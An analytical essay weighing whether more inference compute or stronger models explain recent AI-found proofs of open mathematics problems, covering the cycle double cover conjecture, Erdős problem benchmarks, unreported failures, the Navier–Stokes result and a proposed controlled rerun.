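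On this evidence, the 64 agents probably got OpenAI its proof sooner, but they may not have been necessary. The argument that more compute solves research problems doesn't depend much on running agents in parallel, since one agent working for two days also uses a lot of inference-time compute. But if a single agent could have found the proof with 1% of the tokens, as happened with the sum-product conjecture, the run is a poor example of what large amounts of compute achieve.

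### Training and persistence

Training matters a great deal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 open problems from the collection of questions posed by Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time for each. Bloom, the mathematician who assessed the cycle double cover proof, chose the problems. GPT-6 Astra solved only two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude Fable models solved none.

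An earlier case shows the effect of training within a single model. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the researcher James Lee describes testing a model on the ten First Proof problems while it was still in training. It solved two at the start and, by Lee's estimate, at least three more as training went on. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, so training may not account for all of the improvement, but the improvement is hard to explain without it.

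Sol is already trained, and a mathematician with access to it can only decide how much to let it work, not retrain it. For that mathematician, more computation helps if the model is already good enough for the problem. This is narrower than the claim that more compute solves research problems.

Persistence is harder to separate from computation, because a model that stops early leaves compute unused. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped by itself after a median of about three minutes, although it had three hours. The researchers repeated the test, but whenever the agent stopped, they resumed the session with a message that stated the remaining time and suggested something concrete to try. The median session then lasted the full three hours, and the agent solved seven problems instead of two.

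That is about 58 times the working time for 3.5 times as many solutions. The gain required only something that kept the agent from stopping, not a team or OpenAI's detailed rules. This suggests the eight-hour line in OpenAI's prompt mattered more than the registry of approach families. But the effect depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from zero solutions to four, even though most of its sessions stalled and it kept repeating that it could make no progress. None of the four open-weight models gained more than one solution, and GLM-5.3 fell from two to none.

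Luck could also explain a single success. Huang's seven out of eight would be surprising if the true success rate were below about 47%. By the same standard, one success in one attempt would be surprising only if the rate were below 2.5%. Outsiders also don't know whether this was the first attempt.

A single successful run doesn't show how often a model would solve the same problem if it tried again. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra repeatedly with varying budgets and settings, it solved Erdős problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 571 in one of three.

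### A hard reputation and an easy proof

Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects many more results like this one, with "supposedly 'hard' problems having 'easy' solutions found by LLMs". The magazine concluded that AI companies keep finding easy problems that only looked hard. On this view, the result partly shows that the conjecture was easier to prove than its fame suggested, since it had a short elementary proof.

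Thomas Bloom made a similar but more cautious point in July. He compared the proof with the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI had announced in May, because neither problem turned out to need a big new theory. The Decoder quotes him as expecting AI to solve more conjectures that need only existing theory, "plus a lot of patience and belief". But he thought these were probably a small proportion of open problems, and that nobody could tell in advance which they were.

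The success rate depends heavily on who picks the problems and how, as we would expect if Bloom is right. Zámečník and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved about 120 of the 1,780 open problems they took from research papers, or roughly 7%. The same model solved none of the 68 problems that Bloom picked because they were interesting and apparently difficult. If each of the 68 had the same independent chance of being solved, that result would make a success rate above about 4% unlikely.

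The second test is the better guide to famous conjectures. Its budget of $300 per problem is close to the low end of the estimates for the July run. It was stricter in requiring the model to finish a Lean proof within the budget, which Adamczewski and Bloom warn may substantially understate mathematical ability. The model also had a different prompt and worked without 64 agents or the web. Still, if the cycle double cover conjecture were typical of well-known open problems, Sol should have solved at least a few of the problems in this test.

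The results of the following months make it much harder to say that AI can only solve overlooked easy problems. OpenAI's August release included solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 183, both the subject of numerous papers. Adamczewski and Bloom call these solutions and the one to the unit distance problem "a watershed moment". GPT-6 Astra then disproved Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931 and asks how tightly you can pack a set of whole numbers if no two of its subsets have the same sum. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it released papers on 372 open problems.

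Yao and colleagues' list shows the same trend. It covers 110 problems that people or AI solved between January and September 2026. An AI system produced the key mathematics for 14 of the 34 solutions from the first half of the year and for 41 of the 76 from July to September. The list probably overstates AI's share, because the researchers searched public releases of AI solutions for problems to include.

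Bloom's "small proportion" looked too cautious within three months as a forecast of what AI would solve, but it still looks accurate as a description of what the July model could solve for a few hundred dollars. The later results mostly came from stronger models, so they can't show that proving the cycle double cover conjecture was typical of what Sol could do.

Judging these results by difficulty is complicated. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change in existing methods may solve even a famously hard problem, and that experts may need time to tell such a change from a significant new idea. People considered the cycle double cover conjecture hard until 10 July, but on 11 July they were calling its proof elementary. Some of the autumn's solutions may also look easier once mathematicians have rewritten them.

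### The failures that nobody announced

Bloom remarks that companies report "only the successes, of course", but we can learn little about a method from a success unless we know how often the method fails. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao listed this selective reporting among the main weaknesses of the evidence about AI and mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom, who build on Tao's list, describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator".

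Suppose OpenAI had tried the same prompt on 100 famous conjectures, with a 2% chance of success on each. It would have had about an 87% chance of getting at least one proof to announce, even though the method would fail 98% of the time. There is no evidence that OpenAI tried 100 problems in July, or that it tried only one.

First Proof was different because everyone knew the full set of problems. In February its organisers published ten questions whose answers they had found but not yet released. OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten, and on 20 February it thought at least five were very likely correct. Several others were still under review, and it had withdrawn its earlier support for the attempt at problem 2. Getting half or more right is impressive, but it's a much less striking claim than "AI solves research problem". Howlett (2026) could report the failures along with the successes in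 *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* because the problems had been public from the start.

Even then, the number of attempts was unclear. OpenAI said that for some problems people had chosen the best of a few attempts, and that it had asked the model to expand some proofs after hearing from experts. It called the work "a fast sprint" and acknowledged that a proper evaluation would need a cleaner process. For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees reviewed the answers without knowing their source. For seven of the ten problems, at least one answer received a passing grade.

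OpenAI's later announcements returned to the July pattern. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" but doesn't say what they were selected from. Its cost figure also leaves out failures, counting only the tokens needed to find the solutions, which OpenAI writes would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices. Read literally, that is the total for all ten, or about $200 each, though Willison took it as the cost of each problem.

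According to the September announcement, OpenAI ran its agents on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others, generating about 300 billion output tokens in total. About 130 billion of those went into Navier–Stokes. The other 170 billion or so went into one more announced solution, to a related problem about the Euler equations, and any attempts that failed.

Unreported failures might not make the method expensive. Even 100 runs like the one in July would probably have cost tens of thousands of dollars in output tokens, which is little for a conjecture that specialists had worked on for decades. In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost roughly $10,000 each, including all failed attempts.

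The average is only useful to someone who would accept a solution to any problem on the list. A mathematician who wants to settle one particular conjecture may pay for a hundred runs without getting a solution.

A fair comparison would also consider what people could do with the same money. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi relays the statistician Nate Silver's question about what human mathematicians would achieve with the same resources and strong incentives to work on proofs. Silver points out that most of them also have to teach. thezvi guesses that extra money wouldn't speed them up much in the short term unless they spent it on compute. Nobody has run this comparison, so the claim that computation can replace research effort is missing a human control group as well as a list of failures.

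### Ten thousand agents

The best public evidence that more computation helps a fixed model comes from extra runs on Erdős problems. After the main benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts, with some changes to the agent's setup. The number of solved problems rose from two to five. Astra disproved problem 1 in two of four attempts. Those two cost $405 and $1,384, so the original $300 limit would have stopped both before they finished.

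All the attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 per solved problem in the main benchmark. Astra attempted 56 of the remaining problems two to five times each, 172 attempts in total including those in the main benchmark, and solved none. More spending did lead to more solutions, but a few more attempts made no visible difference for most of the list.

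Older results suggest that repeated runs can stop solving new problems, including some that a better model can solve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled well over 100 runs by GPT-5 and other models of its time. Together they solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, and 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that no other group of runs had solved. OpenAI's release post for GPT-5.6 reports that Sol scored 89% on the first three tiers of the same benchmark. The two figures may not cover the same questions, but the gap is large. However, the pooled runs were separate attempts at problems with known answers, so they are weaker evidence about agents that share their findings for days.

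OpenAI has since tried that on a much larger scale with a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

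| | Cycle double cover | Euler equations | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unreleased | Unreleased, upgraded during the effort |
| Agents at once | Up to 64 | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 |
| Time | Just under 1 hour | About 50 hours | About 88 hours |
| Agent-hours if all worked throughout | Up to 64 | About 5,000 | About 880,000 |
| Output tokens | Not published | Not published | About 130 billion |

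At Sol's launch price, 130 billion output tokens would cost $3.9 million. That fits with Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), in which OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The token count is about 11,000 times the 11.5 million in the illustration of the July run.

OpenAI used 64 agents on the cycle double cover conjecture and 10,000 on Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize Problem, but it also changed the model between the two. It describes the new model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which was itself the successor to GPT-5.6. The better model and the additional compute may both have helped, and the two results don't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require running the new model on Navier–Stokes with 64 agents, or Sol on it with 10,000, and OpenAI has reported neither.

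The Euler result hints that the model's ability explains much of the success, since nearly 100 agents were enough to settle another famous question about fluids, although they took about 50 hours. OpenAI's account also supports this view. OpenAI says it launched the effort because of rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems and because of the "step change" in its new model's performance, and it presents the result as a report on the progress of its models.

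OpenAI's staff also steered the search. After the Euler solution, they decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that succeeded. Without the Euler proof, a run of the same 880,000 agent-hours might have failed.

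Training data may also have had an influence, though probably a minor one. Two mathematicians who had used OpenAI's products were working on a version of the Euler problem at the same time. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the mathematicians' work before it was released. The company thinks de-identified data from their use is unlikely to have improved its models, but says it can't rule this out.

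The October release adds many more successes but doesn't help separate their causes. Without the compute budgets and the failed attempts, the results can't show how the number of solutions grows with computation.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Experimenters could still use the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol for a fair rerun of the cycle double cover problem if they blocked web access. OpenAI released that version before anyone had published the proof, so the model can't have learned the proof in training. Newer models may have been trained on it, so testing them would require a different problem, such as one whose solution nobody has published yet.

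Outsiders can already run a similar setup. The researchers behind *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) ran Codex's second multi-agent system with an adapted version of OpenAI's prompt, on tasks in which the agents had to rediscover published findings. For the conjecture, six setups would cover the main explanations, with 20 runs of each:

| Setup | What it tests against the first setup |
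|---|---|
| Sol, 64 agents, OpenAI's prompt, 11.5 million tokens | How often the original method works |
| Sol, one agent, same prompt and tokens | Whether a team is better than one long search |
| Sol, 64 agents that can't communicate, same total tokens | Whether directing and combining the work helps |
| Sol, 64 agents, plain problem statement, resumed whenever they stop | Whether the prompt adds anything beyond persistence |
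| Sol, one agent, same prompt, 1% of the tokens | Whether the large budget was necessary |
| GPT-5.5, 64 agents, same prompt and tokens | Whether an older model could have done it |

If the team found a proof in 16 of 20 runs and the single agent in 8 of 20, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. If the original method worked in just one of 20 runs, luck or unreported attempts would become the leading explanation for the July result. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) warns that results may depend on small details of the prompt, so the experimenters should also vary the wording within each setup. A separate system could translate the finished proofs into Lean, so formalising them wouldn't use the search budget.

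If GPT-5.5 costs about the same as Sol, the output would cost about $35,000, at $346 for each full-size run. That is less than a sixth of the cost Adamczewski and Bloom report for their runs with GPT-6 Astra. The single-agent runs would take 64 hours each, but they could all run at the same time.

This would explain one proof. Testing the general claim requires running at least two models at two or more budgets on a fixed list of problems, and recording every failure. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of this kind, and their benchmark already covers one budget. At $300 per problem, Sol solved none of the 68 problems and Astra solved two. The smallest such study would also need a second budget. At $3,000 per problem, for example, running the same list would cost up to $204,000 for each model. If Sol then solved as many problems as Astra did for $300, more computation could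 make up for a weaker model. If it still solved none, someone trying to prove a famous conjecture with only Sol would probably do better to wait for the next model.
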